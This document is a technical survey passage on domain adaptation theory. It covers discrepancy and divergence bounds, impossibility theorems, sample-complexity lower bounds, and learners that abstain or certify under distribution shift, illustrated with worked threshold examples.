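In 2012, Mohri and Muñoz Medina introduced the Y-discrepancy, which uses target labels. It is the largest difference between err_S(h) and err_T(h) over single models h in H. A model's target error is therefore at most its source error plus the Y-discrepancy, with no λ term. In the threshold example, the Y-discrepancy is 0.4, reached at threshold 1.

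*Regularized Transport Weights* (2026), which studies how to choose points for labelling, instead compares differences in error between pairs of models, so changes that affect all models equally cancel out. If target labels in a regression problem have extra random noise with variance 0.2, every model's squared error rises by 0.2. The Y-discrepancy may rise too, but the pairwise version and the ranking of the models stay the same.

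Estimating either quantity requires labelled target examples. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) gives discrepancy bounds for learners that have labels from both distributions. The bounds hold simultaneously for all weightings of the pooled examples within a set distance of a reference weighting, so the learner can choose any of these weightings after seeing the data.

The proof of the λ bound applies the discrepancy only to the trained model h and the joint model h*. Since the learner knows h, we can fix it and take the maximum over only the other model. For h_0.62, this lowers the discrepancy from 0.5 to 0.38. The source-guided discrepancy of Kuroki and colleagues fixes h*_S instead. Redko and colleagues report that this discrepancy is much easier to estimate for classification error and that its bound is never looser than the original bound.

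*Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (2014) lets the source weights differ from model to model. The method assumes that at least one model in H″, a set of models chosen to be close to the source labels, approximates the target labels well. For each candidate h, it computes the largest and smallest average loss h can have on target inputs when a member of H″ supplies the labels, and uses the midpoint as its estimate of h's target error. The resulting guarantee is better than that of plain discrepancy minimisation for some choices of H″. Mohri suggests using a small number of target labels to set the size of H″.

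**Using margins.** A neural network usually gives each label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses these scores to define the margin disparity discrepancy, which compares the trained network's labels with a second network's scores. If the second network scores the same label highest by at least a chosen margin, the disagreement is 0. It rises to 1 as the lead shrinks to nothing. The discrepancy is the largest amount, over possible second networks, by which average disagreement on the target exceeds that on the source. Greater disagreement on the source than on the target no longer counts. Because the disagreement changes gradually with the scores, it suits training by gradient descent.

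Localization, which keeps only models with source error at most r, also reduces the discrepancy for the lines with squared loss. If the true slope is 0.5 and the target is [0.5, 1], the localized discrepancy is 3r, or 0.03 for r = 0.01, versus 0.25 for the full class. The bound still requires h* to be among the models kept, and we cannot confirm this from source data.

**Matching what training minimises.** Domain-adversarial training adjusts a network's features until a second network can no longer tell source from target. In practice this minimises a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than the HΔH-divergence. Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, give bounds for the wider family of f-divergences, which have the form

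D_φ(S, T) = E_T[ φ(p_S(x)/p_T(x)) ],

where p_S and p_T are the densities and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. An f-divergence also equals the largest value of E_S[g] − E_T[φ*(g)] over all functions g, where φ*(u) is the maximum of uv − φ(v) over v ≥ 0. Acuna and colleagues allow g to be only the loss between the trained model and another model in H, and take the absolute value of the difference. Target error is then at most source error plus this discrepancy plus λ. In their experiments on language and images, the version based on the Pearson χ² divergence outperformed earlier methods without their additional techniques.

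However, the absolute value makes the discrepancy too large. For the Pearson divergence, φ*(0) = 0 and φ*(1) = 1.25. If source and target are identical and two models disagree on 60% of inputs, the difference is 0.6 − 0.6 × 1.25 = −0.15, so the discrepancy is at least 0.15 even though there is no shift. This contradicts a lemma of Acuna and colleagues that the discrepancy never exceeds the f-divergence, which is 0 here. Their bound on target error still holds but is looser than necessary. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* removes the absolute value.

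### Wasserstein distance and smoothness

The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, is the smallest average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If a model's loss changes by at most c per unit of distance between inputs, a condition called Lipschitz continuity, then its error differs by at most c·W₁ between the two distributions. This bound holds even if the distributions do not overlap.

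Threshold classifiers are not smooth. Suppose all source inputs are at 0.599, all target inputs are at 0.601, and the true threshold is 0.6. Then W₁ is only 0.002, but the error of h_0.7 is 0 on the source and 1 on the target.

If y = x, the squared loss of these lines changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The W₁ distance from [0, 1] to [0.5, 1] is 0.25, so the error can change by at most 0.5. For the target [0.309, 0.809], W₁ is about 0.13, which gives a limit of 0.26, but the discrepancy is zero, so no line's error changes. W₁ counts every movement of the inputs, including movements that do not affect the error of any model in the class.

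### Measuring covariate and concept shift together

In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) use transport to replace λ with a term that can be estimated from labelled samples. They start from the problem that the average gap between the labelling functions f_S and f_T on target inputs is undetermined if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, because f_S has no determined value there.

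Their solution is to compare labels at paired inputs rather than at the same input. A transport plan γ* pairs source inputs with nearby target inputs by minimising the average distance within pairs plus β times an entropy penalty. The penalty makes the plan unique when β is positive. The minimum is the covariate shift, C_x. The concept shift, C_y, is the average W₁ distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. The bound is

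err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + a·b·C_x + c·C_y,

where a limits how fast the model's prediction changes with the input, b how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and c how fast the loss changes with the label. It covers regression, classification with any number of labels, and noisy labels.

C_y can be positive even when the labelling rule has not changed, because paired inputs may differ. Suppose y = x on both the source, [0, 1], and the target, [0.5, 1]. Without the entropy penalty, paired inputs differ by 0.25 on average, and so do their labels. For the line 0.8x and absolute loss, the bound is 0.1 + 0.8·0.25 + 0.25 = 0.55, while the true target error is 0.15.

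Estimating C_x is difficult with many features. The transport cost between two samples is too high on average, even if both come from the same distribution. For small β, this bias shrinks only like N^(−1/d) with N examples and d features, so with 20 features, halving the bias would take about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for the bias by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the squared distances between halves of the same sample. In simulations with 70 features, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance.

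Estimating C_y requires target labels, and anyone who has them can also measure the model's target error directly. The method is therefore mainly useful for working out how much of a failure comes from each kind of shift.

Chen and Xia tried this on a competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes, with 9,000 mutations from 180 families. They trained a small network on 60 families and estimated the bound for each of the other 120. The estimates were mostly just above the measured errors. Chen and Xia attribute the network's poor generalisation to large concept shift between families.

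They also tested image classifiers, measuring shift in the networks' internal features so that only the final linear layer had to be smooth. On handwritten digits whose colours changed between domains, two methods that align source and target features had lower bounds and lower errors. On PACS, a set of 9,991 images in different visual styles, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the test error during training.

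## What no learner can guarantee without assumptions

Nearly all the bounds on target error in the last two sections contain a term that depends on target labels. The bounds apply to any trained model, even one trained without the target inputs. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, remarks that such bounds show when domain adaptation is not needed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that assuming covariate shift is not enough to let a learner avoid the extra terms by making better use of the target inputs.

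In their setting, the learner receives m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs. It must return a function from inputs to labels, which need not be in H. (Stavropoulos studies learners that may refuse to return one.) One theorem assumes covariate shift and a small HΔH-divergence, and the other assumes covariate shift and a small joint error λ.

**Covariate shift and small λ do not guarantee low target error.** For every ε > 0, there are a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and λ ≤ ε but gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

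**Covariate shift and small divergence do not suffice.** The same statement holds with d_HΔH ≤ ε in place of λ ≤ ε.

The first theorem requires that, on some part of the input space, at least three of the sets that models label 1 are nested inside one another. The second requires a VC dimension much smaller than the number of possible inputs. Thresholds on [0, 1] and linear classifiers meet both conditions.

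### Two targets that produce the same data

The proof of the second theorem uses 2,000 points in a row on [0, 1]. The target distribution is uniform on the odd-numbered points, and the source distribution is uniform on the even-numbered ones. All source points have label 0. Any two thresholds disagree on an interval. Because target and source points alternate, their counts in that interval differ by at most one. Each point has probability 0.001 under its own distribution, so the divergence is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002.

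Now consider two possible targets. In one, every target point has label 0, and in the other, every target point has label 1. Covariate shift holds for both, because no input occurs in both distributions and so no input changes its label. The argument then has four steps:

1. The labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs have the same distribution whichever target is the true one, so the learner cannot tell the two apart.
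2. Whatever function h the learner returns, its label for each target point is wrong for exactly one of the two targets. Its two target errors therefore sum to 1.
3. For every possible data set, then, the learner's error is at least 1/2 on at least one of the targets.
4. Divide the possible data sets into those that lead to an error of at least 1/2 on the all-0 target and those that lead to an error above 1/2 on the all-1 target. These two groups cover everything, so one of them has probability at least 1/2. The corresponding target is the one on which the learner fails.

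More data do not help, since the argument holds even if the learner knows the source distribution and the target inputs exactly. A learner that always answers 0 has error 0 on the first target and error 1 on the second. A learner can therefore do well on one target by luck, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers both.

Only the λ term in the bound differs between the two targets. If all target labels are 0, the threshold 0 makes no errors and λ is 0. If they are all 1, a threshold that gets k target points right gets at least k − 1 source points wrong. The two errors sum to at least (1,000 − k)/1,000 + (k − 1)/1,000 = 0.999, so λ = 0.999. For the threshold 0, the λ bound is 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1, which equals its error on the all-1 target.

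The running example gives a simpler case of the first theorem. Let the source be uniform on [0, 0.5] with every label 1, and let the target be uniform on [0.5, 1]. If the true threshold is 0.5, every target label is 0, and if it is 1, every target label is 1. In both cases one threshold fits source and target perfectly, so λ = 0, and covariate shift holds. The learner again sees the same data in both cases, so it must choose a classifier without knowing which case it is in. Because the target labels are opposite, that classifier's target errors in the two cases sum to 1. No learner can therefore guarantee a target error below 0.5, which the threshold 0.75 achieves in both cases.

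### Reweighting in two nearly identical tasks

In one example from the last section, reweighting source examples to match the target inputs raised target error from 0 to 0.3. Ben-David and colleagues give a more extreme pair of tasks with a parameter ε, which we set to 0.05.

The source inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. Their labels are 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and 1 everywhere else. The target inputs are uniform on [0.95, 1]. On the original source sample, the best threshold is 0.85, which is wrong only for inputs above 0.95, where it predicts 0. These inputs make up 5% of the source. Reweighting puts nearly all the weight on source examples above 0.95. These have label 1, so the best threshold moves to 1.

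| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Label of every target input | 1 | 0 |
| Covariate shift | Holds | Fails |
| λ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Half the divergence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Target error without reweighting | 1 | 0 |
| Target error with reweighting | 0 | 1 |

Reweighting reduces the divergence to almost 0 in both tasks, but λ between the reweighted source and the target is 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. The learner receives the same data in both tasks, so it cannot check whether reweighting will help.

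The second task violates covariate shift, because inputs above 0.95 have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. By itself, it therefore does not show that reweighting can fail under covariate shift. To prove the first theorem, Ben-David and colleagues restore covariate shift by interleaving source and target points above 0.95. They place the source on every second point, all with label 1, and the target on the points in between. The target labels there can then be all 1 or all 0 without any input having different labels in the source and target. λ is at most about 0.10 in both cases, and the learner still cannot tell them apart.

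### What small divergence and small λ guarantee

The remaining pair of assumptions, small divergence and small λ, does suffice, even for a learner that simply minimises its observed source error. The lowest source error in H is at most λ, because the joint model h* does at least that well. Substituting this into the λ bound gives, for the learned model ĥ,

err_T(ĥ) ≤ 2λ + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + sampling error.

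Only the sampling error shrinks with more data, and the definition of "suffices" in the 2010 paper allows for this. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there must be sample sizes and a limit on divergence and λ such that, on every task below the limit, the learner comes within ε of the best model in H with probability at least 1 − δ. For a tolerance of 0.1, it is enough that 2λ plus half the divergence is at most 0.05 and the sampling error is at most 0.05.

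For a task with fixed, positive λ, however, the learner may never approach the best model in the class. In the earlier example, the inputs stay uniform and the true threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.8, so λ is 0.2. It would also be 0.2 if the threshold moved to 0.4. These two targets disagree on 0.4 of the inputs, so any learner's errors on them sum to at least 0.4, and at least one of those errors is 0.2 or more. No learner can therefore guarantee an error below 0.2, even though the class contains a perfect model for each target.

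The theorems rule out a guarantee for every task that satisfies covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions, but adaptation can still succeed on an individual task with large divergence. In the first reweighting task, half the divergence is 0.95, yet reweighting brings the target error to 0. Redko and colleagues summarise the theorems as saying that adaptation requires both small divergence and small λ, which is too strong if applied to single tasks.

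### How much data overlap requires

In the constructions above, the source never produces the inputs on which the learner is tested. A natural remedy is to assume that the source and target overlap. The weight ratio C measures this overlap as the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability over all inputs that the target can produce. If C = 1/2, every target input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target.

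Under covariate shift, every model then satisfies err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h)/C. In the original running example, with source [0, 1] and target [0.5, 1], the ratio of source to target density is 1/2, and the target error was at most twice the source error. If the learner is given a class of small VC dimension that contains a perfect model for the source, it can aim for a source error half as large as the desired target error, and it needs no target data. Ben-David notes that the bound may become meaningless when the source error cannot go to 0. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the bound in this example cannot go below 0.2.

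Knowing a class with a perfect model for the target is much less useful. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, consider a class with only two models, one that always answers 1 and one that always answers 0. They assume covariate shift, C ≥ 1/2, and that one of the two models is perfect on the target. The divergence is 0, because the two models disagree on every input. If N is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ < 1/2, no learner can guarantee target error at most ε with probability 1 − δ unless the source and target samples together contain at least

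√( (1 − 2(ε + δ))·N )

examples. With ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 775 examples for a million possible inputs. For inputs made of 100 yes-or-no features, it is about 870 trillion. A single labelled target example would settle the matter.

A task of this kind shows where the square root comes from. Let the source be uniform on a million inputs and the target uniform on a random half of them. Inputs in the target's half all have one label, and the rest have the other. About half the source examples have label 1 whichever label the target has, so the learner can identify the target's label only if some input appears in both samples. With 387 examples from each distribution, the expected number of such matches is 387²/1,000,000, or about 0.15. The source labels follow no simple pattern, so no small class contains a perfect model for the source, and λ is 0.5.

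### Smoothness and the use of unlabelled target inputs

If nearby inputs tend to have the same label, the learner no longer needs exact matches. Ben-David and Urner proved a second lower bound for this case. Suppose inputs with d features lie in the unit cube, and inputs with different labels are always at least 1/K apart. The other assumptions stay the same. The required total is then at least

√( (K + 1)^d·(1 − 2(ε + δ)) ).

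For K = 9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 8 examples with two features and 7.7 billion with twenty. Smoothness removes the dependence on the number of possible inputs, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

Ben-David considers a strict gap between the labels unrealistically optimistic for natural tasks. A weaker condition, probabilistic Lipschitzness, lets some inputs lie near the boundary. For tasks where each input has a fixed label, at most a fraction φ(K) of the target may lie within 1/K of an input with the other label. Ben-David, Urner and Shalev-Shwartz used this condition to analyse the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each target input the label of the closest of m source examples. Under covariate shift and a weight ratio of C, its expected target error is at most

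2·opt + φ(K) + 4K·(√d/C)·m^(−1/(d+1))

for every K, where opt is the lowest target error that any classifier can achieve. This guarantee needs no target inputs at all. In the running example, opt is 0 and, for K ≥ 10, φ(K) = 4/K. With 100 million source examples, the best choice of K gives a bound of about 0.11. With 10,000 examples the bound is vacuous, although the rule's expected error is only about 0.0001. With ten features, halving the last term takes 2,048 times as much data.

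Unlabelled target inputs become useful when the learner knows a class that fits the target but may not fit the source. In ordinary learning without shift, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, concluded that unlabelled data cannot improve sample-size guarantees without very strong assumptions. Under shift, unlabelled inputs have an additional use, because they show which source examples are relevant. Ben-David and Urner analyse a learner that works in three steps:

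1. Divide the unit cube into boxes with diagonal γ.
2. Discard every source example in a box that contains no target input.
3. Return the model in H with the lowest error on the remaining examples.

The guarantee assumes covariate shift and a weight ratio of at least 1/2 on suitable parts of the boxes. It also assumes that the true label and the label from some good model in H both stay constant within a margin γ around a target input. The number of source labels needed then depends on the VC dimension of H in the usual way, not on the number of possible inputs. In the task with two constant models, filtering would leave only source examples with the target's label.

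The data requirement shifts to the unlabelled sample, which must be large enough to cover the boxes that matter. For γ = 0.1 there are 225 boxes with two features and about 10^15 with ten. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect, but not in such numbers. The filter also assumes covariate shift. In the second reweighting task above, it would keep exactly the source examples whose labels are wrong for the target.

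A learner can also need target inputs when the final model must belong to a particular class, for instance because the model must be fast or easy to interpret. Suppose the points −1, 0 and 1 on a line have labels 1, 0 and 1. The source gives each point probability 1/3. The target gives probability 1/2 to 0 and 1/2 to one of the two ends. A linear classifier can label 0 and either end correctly, but not all three points. Without target inputs, a learner that must return a linear classifier cannot know which end the target includes, so it has error at least 1/2 on one of the two possible targets.

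Nearest neighbour labels all three points correctly, but it is not a linear classifier. Ben-David describes a learner that first uses nearest neighbour to label the unlabelled target inputs, then trains a linear classifier on the newly labelled inputs.

### Are the constructions too artificial?

One could object that nobody expects to see 2,000 alternating points with opposite labels in practice. This objection applies to some extent to the second theorem, because smoothness assumptions can exclude its construction. It applies much less to the first. In the threshold version, both possible targets are simple rules, and the only difficulty is that the source stops at 0.5. A diagnostic model trained on adults and used on children may be in a similar position.

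Real distributions may overlap at least slightly, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving each missing point a tiny probability would not change the phenomenon. If the source gives the target's points a total probability of one in a million, 10,000 source examples will contain none of them about 99% of the time. Slight overlap does weaken the theorems, because a learner with enough data would eventually succeed, but no sample size chosen in advance works for every such task.

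The 2010 paper also points out that when possible inputs greatly outnumber examples, as with emails or photographs, the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples. Any combination of source and target labels is then consistent with covariate shift. For such data, covariate shift constrains the labels only when combined with another assumption that links the labels of different inputs, such as smoothness or a restricted class.

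Dong and colleagues object to worst-case analysis because it emphasises tasks that are hard but rare. They instead give the learner a prior (a probability distribution over possible tasks) and measure its average target error. In one example, the target is uniform on [−1, 1], and the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that interval. The source covers only [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. The best learner returns the threshold 0, which has error 0.5 in the worst case but 0.25 on average. Even unlimited data from this source cannot lower that average. If the source also covers [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], the average falls to about 0.06.

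The prior can also make a seemingly hopeless task easy. In another of their examples, the source inputs lie on a vertical segment in the plane, centred at the origin, and the target inputs lie on a parallel segment one unit to the right, at an unknown height. The true boundary is a line through the origin and the midpoint of the target segment, but the learner does not know which side has label 1. The HΔH-divergence is at its maximum because two models can agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target. The learner can still approach zero error, because the target inputs reveal the midpoint and the label of one source point away from the origin shows which side has label 1.

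This success depends on knowing in advance that the boundary passes through the middle of the target inputs. If it could pass anywhere through the segment, the same data would fit many different target labellings, and the indistinguishable-targets argument would apply again.

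## Learners that test for shift and may refuse to predict

The impossibility theorems apply to learners that must label every input. In the simplest case from the last section, the source covers only [0, 0.5] and the target covers [0.5, 1]. A learner that may refuse to predict can look at the unlabelled target inputs, find that they lie where it has no labels, and make no prediction.

A learner that always declines to predict never errs, so declining must be limited. The two main frameworks both require the learner to decline rarely when the inputs come from the source distribution. They differ in whether the learner declines single inputs or the whole target sample.

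### Abstaining on single inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study learners that return a model h and a set of accepted inputs. They assume that one model in H labels both source and target correctly. The learner must keep two probabilities small: that a target input is accepted and h labels it wrongly, and that a source input is rejected. They call this PQ learning, after P for the source and Q for the target.

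No learner can guarantee a low rejection rate on target inputs, because it should reject nearly everything when the target is far from the source. But the target rejection rate is at most the source rejection rate plus TV(S, T).

Their algorithm, Rejectron, accepts all inputs at first and then works as follows:

1. Train h to make no errors on n labelled source examples.
2. Look for a model c in H that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on accepted inputs that make up more than a fraction ε of the target sample.
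3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The true labelling function is a candidate for c, because it belongs to H and agrees with h on the source examples. So when the search fails, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the target sample. The algorithm never rejects a training input, and it stops within 1/ε rounds, which keeps the rejection rule simple enough to reject few new source inputs.

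In the earlier example, the source is [0.5, 1], the target is [0, 1], the true threshold is 0.2, and h_0.5 has target error 0.3. The model h_0 fits the source equally well but disagrees with h_0.5 on half the target, so Rejectron rejects everything below 0.5. It then makes no errors and rejects no source inputs, but it rejects half the target, a fraction equal to the total variation distance between source and target.

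With n target inputs as well, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the source rejection rate is at most ε* and the error on accepted target inputs at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √( 8d·ln(2n)/n ) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

and d is the VC dimension. For thresholds, 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.094. Up to logarithms it shrinks like √(d/n), compared with d/n in ordinary learning when the class contains a perfect model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can beat √(d/n), even with unlimited target inputs.

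A version of the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the target inputs after seeing h. This matters for spam, where someone who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send it thousands of times. In an experiment on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues made half the test set out of near-copies of eight misclassified images. SelectiveNet, which learns what to reject using only source data, had an error rate of 77% on this test, compared with 0.8% when capital letters replaced the near-copies. A simplified relative of Rejectron trains a classifier to tell source from target images and rejects those that look like target images. With a suitable cut-off, it had a low error rate and rejected few source images on both tests.

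Imperfect labels make the guarantee much weaker. If we know only that some model in H has error at most η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the target error and the source rejection rate are both below √(η/8). For η = 0.02, that is 0.05. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using abstention as a substitute for representative data, because a system may reject some groups of people far more often than others.

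### Accepting or refusing the whole target sample

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the best model in H for an artificial data set, which may take too long. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) notes that researchers believe PQ learning is infeasible for arbitrary source distributions, even for very simple classes. The paper gives efficient algorithms that assume the source inputs follow a known, simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, but assume nothing about the target inputs.

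The learner either refuses to predict or accepts and returns a model for the whole target. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness requires that if the learner accepts, its model has target error at most ε when λ = 0, or in general at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Completeness requires that the learner accept whenever the source and target inputs have the same distribution.

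The algorithm for halfspaces shows how a test can achieve both. A halfspace is a linear classifier that labels each input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. Suppose that inputs have d features, that source inputs are standard Gaussian, and that one halfspace with its boundary through the origin labels both source and target inputs correctly. Its direction is the unit vector v perpendicular to the boundary, and the label of x depends on the sign of v·x.

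1. Find a direction v̂ that labels every source example correctly. Under the Gaussian, two such halfspaces disagree with probability equal to the angle between them divided by π, so a low source error means a small angle. Up to constants and logarithms, (d/ε)^1.5 examples are enough to bring v̂ within r = ε^1.5/(10√d) of the true direction.
2. For each target input x, check whether all directions within r of v̂ give it the same label. They can differ only if x is near the boundary, with |v̂·x| at most r times the length of x.
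3. Refuse if more than 3ε/4 of the target sample fails this check. Otherwise accept and return v̂.

The true direction is one of those in step 2, so v̂ is right on every target input that passes the check. If the learner accepts, v̂ therefore has error at most 3ε/4 on the target sample. With enough target inputs, sampling error adds at most ε/4, so the total error is at most ε.

Completeness requires that few Gaussian inputs lie near the boundary. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, r is about 0.0003 and a typical input has length 10, so such an input fails the check only if it is within about 0.003 of the boundary. About 0.25% of Gaussian inputs are that close, far below the limit of 7.5%.

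This test does not measure how similar the source and target distributions are. A Gaussian target centred ten units from the boundary passes, although its total variation distance from the source is almost 1, while a target concentrated along the boundary fails.

If no halfspace is perfect, the learner can still bound the angle between v̂ and the joint model h* by a constant times λ + ε. It then runs a different test to certify that every halfspace at a small angle to v̂ disagrees with v̂ on a proportionally small share of the target sample. The target error of v̂ is at most the target error of h* plus the disagreement between the two, so it is at most a constant times λ, plus ε.

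Halfspaces whose boundary misses the origin are harder. If the boundary is √d away from the origin, almost all source examples have the same label, so the learner can't infer the boundary's direction from them. Inputs that could lie on either side then make up a constant fraction of the Gaussian, and a learner using the first test would refuse to predict even without shift. In this case, the learner of Klivans and colleagues uses that one label for every input and compares moments (averages of products of up to about log(1/ε) features) between the target sample and the Gaussian. If the moments match, few target inputs can lie far out in any direction, so few can lie beyond the boundary.

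### What certification costs

The table gives running times for this kind of learner. The notation Õ hides logarithmic factors.

| Class | Source inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian and similar | Any | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | λ = 0 | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on bits | Any | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
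| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on bits | Any | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on bits | Any | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

The last three rows come from one general method, which fits a polynomial to the source labels and checks that the target moments match. It guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε, which is vacuous once λ exceeds about 0.03.

Some classes, such as convex sets and monotone functions of bits, are much harder to certify than to learn. A monotone function's value never drops from 1 to 0 when a bit switches on. Without shift, known algorithms learn both classes in roughly 2^√d time. Klivans and colleagues prove that for ε up to 0.1 and large d, a learner that must meet soundness and completeness needs at least 2^(0.04d) source examples or at least that many target inputs, even when λ = 0.

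### Shift multiaccuracy

The usual soundness condition allows an error of λ + opt_S + ε, where opt_S is the lowest source error in H. If source and target are identical, λ is twice opt_S, so the limit is three times opt_S, plus ε. Ordinary learning achieves opt_S + ε. Stavropoulos removes the separate opt_S term with a new measure, the shift multiaccuracy error:

SMA(h) = sup over h′ in H of { Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − err_S(h′) }.

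If SMA(h) is small, then h disagrees with each model in H on the target at most slightly more often than that model disagrees with the labels on the source. The learner can estimate SMA(h) without target labels.

Let MA(h) be the same expression with source inputs in place of target inputs. Let disc_h be the discrepancy with h fixed, which is the largest value of Pr_T[h ≠ h′] − Pr_S[h ≠ h′] over h′. Two inequalities connect the new measure to training and to target error.

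The first inequality is SMA(h) ≤ MA(h) + disc_h. For any h′, Pr_T[h ≠ h′] is at most Pr_S[h ≠ h′] + disc_h, and Pr_S[h ≠ h′] is at most err_S(h′) + MA(h). Subtracting err_S(h′) gives the result.

The second bound is err_T(h) ≤ SMA(h) + λ. By the triangle inequality, err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h*) + Pr_T[h ≠ h*]. The last term is at most err_S(h*) + SMA(h), and err_S(h*) + err_T(h*) = λ.

Together they give

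err_T(h) ≤ λ + disc_h + MA(h).

The classical bound has the source error err_S(h) in place of MA(h). No model in H can have source error below opt_S, but known algorithms can make MA(h) as small as desired if h may be randomised.

In the earlier example without shift, where a random tenth of the labels differ from h_0.6, λ is 0.2 and disc_h is 0. For inputs uniform on [0, 1], the two bounds compare as follows.

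| Model | MA(h) | New bound | Classical bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_0.6 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| h_0.6 with a random tenth of its answers reversed | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Reversing answers improves the guarantee but nearly doubles the error, because SMA(h) covers every way of labelling the target. Stavropoulos proves that SMA(h) equals the largest value err_T(h) − λ can take across these labellings. For instance, if all target labels were 0, h_0.6 would have error 0.6 and λ would be 0.58. Someone with reason to think that the target labels resemble the source labels should still prefer h_0.6.

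The new measure also leads to a lower bound for halfspaces. Hardness results for ordinary learning did not carry over under the old soundness condition, because they concern an error of opt_S + ε and the condition allowed about three times opt_S. Stavropoulos requires SMA(h) ≤ ε instead. Without shift, a learner that meets this condition achieves MA(h) ≤ ε, and a 2026 reduction turns it into an ordinary learner with error opt_S + O(√ε). Ordinary learning of halfspaces to within ε takes time d^Ω(1/ε²) for Gaussian inputs, so replacing ε with √ε gives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε). The best known algorithm takes d^Õ(1/ε²). The lower bound covers statistical query algorithms, which use estimated averages instead of individual examples and include many common methods, such as gradient descent.

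Stavropoulos also gives upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed. If m examples bring the Rademacher complexity of the class on source inputs down to ε, m times a polynomial in 1/ε is enough. If the complexity is still above a constant times ε at sample size m, the learner needs at least about √m examples, provided that m is at least a constant times 1/ε² and the class satisfies mild conditions. This lower bound holds even if a model in H labels the source perfectly. Ordinary learning for a known input distribution can need far fewer examples, so the gap for monotone functions and convex sets is part of a general pattern.

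### A pure change in labels passes every test

Every test in this section uses target inputs but no target labels. If the input distribution stays the same and only the correct labels change, completeness requires the learner to accept. In the earlier example where the true threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.8, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ, even if it returns h_0.6, whose target error is 0.2.

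This is why λ must stay in the guarantee. Klivans and colleagues prove it by comparing two targets that have the same inputs as the source. One keeps the source's labels, and the other reverses every label. The learner sees the same data in both cases and must accept both times. On the unchanged target λ is 0, so its model must have error at most ε. The same model then has error at least 1 − ε on the reversed target, where λ is 1. Therefore, no guarantee of the form c·λ + ε can hold with c well below 1. They call the reversed target contrived, but the moving threshold shows that the tests can't detect an ordinary change of labels either.

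### Small shifts, richer classes and neural networks

Completeness says nothing about targets that differ slightly from the source, so a learner could refuse after any detectable change. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give learners that must accept whenever the total variation distance between the inputs is at most θ. Write λ_S and λ_T for the source and target errors of h*, which add up to λ. For any R > 1 chosen in advance, the error after acceptance is at most

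λ_T + R·(λ_S + opt_S) + θ·R/(R − 1) + ε.

Taking R close to 1 gives the simpler bound λ + opt_S + 4√θ + ε, where the shift term 4√θ is 0.4 for θ = 0.01. With R = 2, the shift term falls to 0.02, but λ_S and opt_S are doubled.

The same paper extends abstention on single inputs to richer classes. The learner first fits a model to the source labels. It then takes the accepted target inputs that the model gives one particular label and looks for a polynomial whose average over them is much larger than the corresponding source average. It rejects the inputs on which the polynomial is largest, choosing the cut-off so that the rejected region contains at least R times as much of the target as of the source. It repeats this until no such polynomial is left. Because every rejected region meets this ratio, the learner rejects at most about 1/R of the source in total. The error on accepted target inputs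 is at most λ_T + R·(λ_S + opt_S) + ε. For example, if λ_S and opt_S are both 0.01, setting R = 10 limits source rejections to about 10% and gives an error bound of λ_T + 0.2 + ε.

The method works for classes in which every model lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average gap on the source is small. Earlier algorithms needed the average squared gap to be small, which is stricter. For DNF formulas of size s (an "or" of several "and" conditions) on uniform bits, the running time falls from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s). Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient algorithms need such polynomials.

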